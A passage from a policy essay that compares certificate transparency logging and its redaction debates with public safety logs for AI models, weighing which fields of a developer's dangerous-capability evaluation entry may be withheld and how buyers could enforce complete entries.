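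Outsiders can still check whether the reasoning in a safety record holds up. The assessment of Mythos 5.1 agreed, based on the public evidence, that the model probably couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, and it criticised Anthropic for relying on so few human judges. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for transparency and verifiability. Entry 58 mostly fails this condition, because such readers could learn a good deal from it but couldn't confirm its central number.

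Browsers could reject certificates that did not comply, but nothing similar happens to an AI model. If Alder publishes a defective entry, Alder 3 works just as well. California's maximum penalty for a violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that has to publish risk assessments there.

A government department or a large cloud provider could create a substitute by refusing any model without a complete log entry. This rule would check only the form of the entry. Chrome's check is also only on form, and it works because domain owners then read the logs. A buyer's rule would likewise need reviewers to read the safety records.

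Companies that needed to keep server names secret could instead use wildcard certificates or private CAs. Nick Lamb, who ran a private CA at work, thought that redaction didn't belong on the open web but might be useful in private systems. For example, two rival companies might share a commercial CA that promised each of them exclusive use of its own names, and a redacted log would let both check that the CA kept its promise.

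AI developers also have other ways to keep secrets out of the log. California's confidential channel for incidents and internal risks would not normally cover the test content for a public model, but Alder could show that content to a reviewer, or could keep the model in-house instead of releasing it. However, a company that moves a server to a private CA bears most of the risk itself, while a dangerous model can harm people outside the company even if only staff use it.

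Disclosing domain names did limited harm. Lamb asked in April 2016 whether anyone had evidence of actual problems caused by full logging, and later studies found many leaks but little serious damage. This condition probably holds for most fields of entry 58 too. It fails for the test content, the field that matters most to public safety, because one published protocol could contribute to many deaths and nobody could withdraw it.

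The comparison therefore supports banning redaction of particular fields more than banning all redaction. Chrome could demand the whole name because the name was the only sensitive thing in the entry and the owner could use it immediately. The rules for an AI log can likewise require unredacted scores and sample sizes, but not laboratory steps.

### An entry reading "evaluation passed, details withheld"

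This entry reveals much less than `?.example.com`, though it looks like the AI equivalent. The owner of example.com could see which CA had issued a certificate for its domain and hold that CA accountable for what it had signed. "Evaluation passed" records only the developer's opinion of its own test and omits both the danger and the threshold.

Even the word "passed" is ambiguous. In a test of dangerous abilities, it might mean that the model completed the tasks or that it failed them and is safe to release.

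The entry "evaluation passed, details withheld" is closer to `*.?.com`, which Sleevi ruled out in 2016 because it gave monitors no information about the CA's behaviour. Domain owners could not recognise such a certificate entry as their own, just as readers of the safety log entry could not tell what to ask about.

An entry equivalent to `?.example.com` would read "Alder 3 reached the Bio-1 threshold; score and method withheld; released with a filter". A reader would know which model and which danger it concerned, and could ask Alder how well the filter worked. The owner of example.com could prove control of the domain and press the CA for the missing name, but a member of the public has no similar standing with Alder. This is a reason to publish more than this entry does.

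Entry 58 does include more public information. A reader can see that 42 of 50 is above 80%, that the margin of error is wide and that Alder released the model anyway. But the reader still has to rely on the reviewer to know whether those 50 tasks had much to do with making a weapon.
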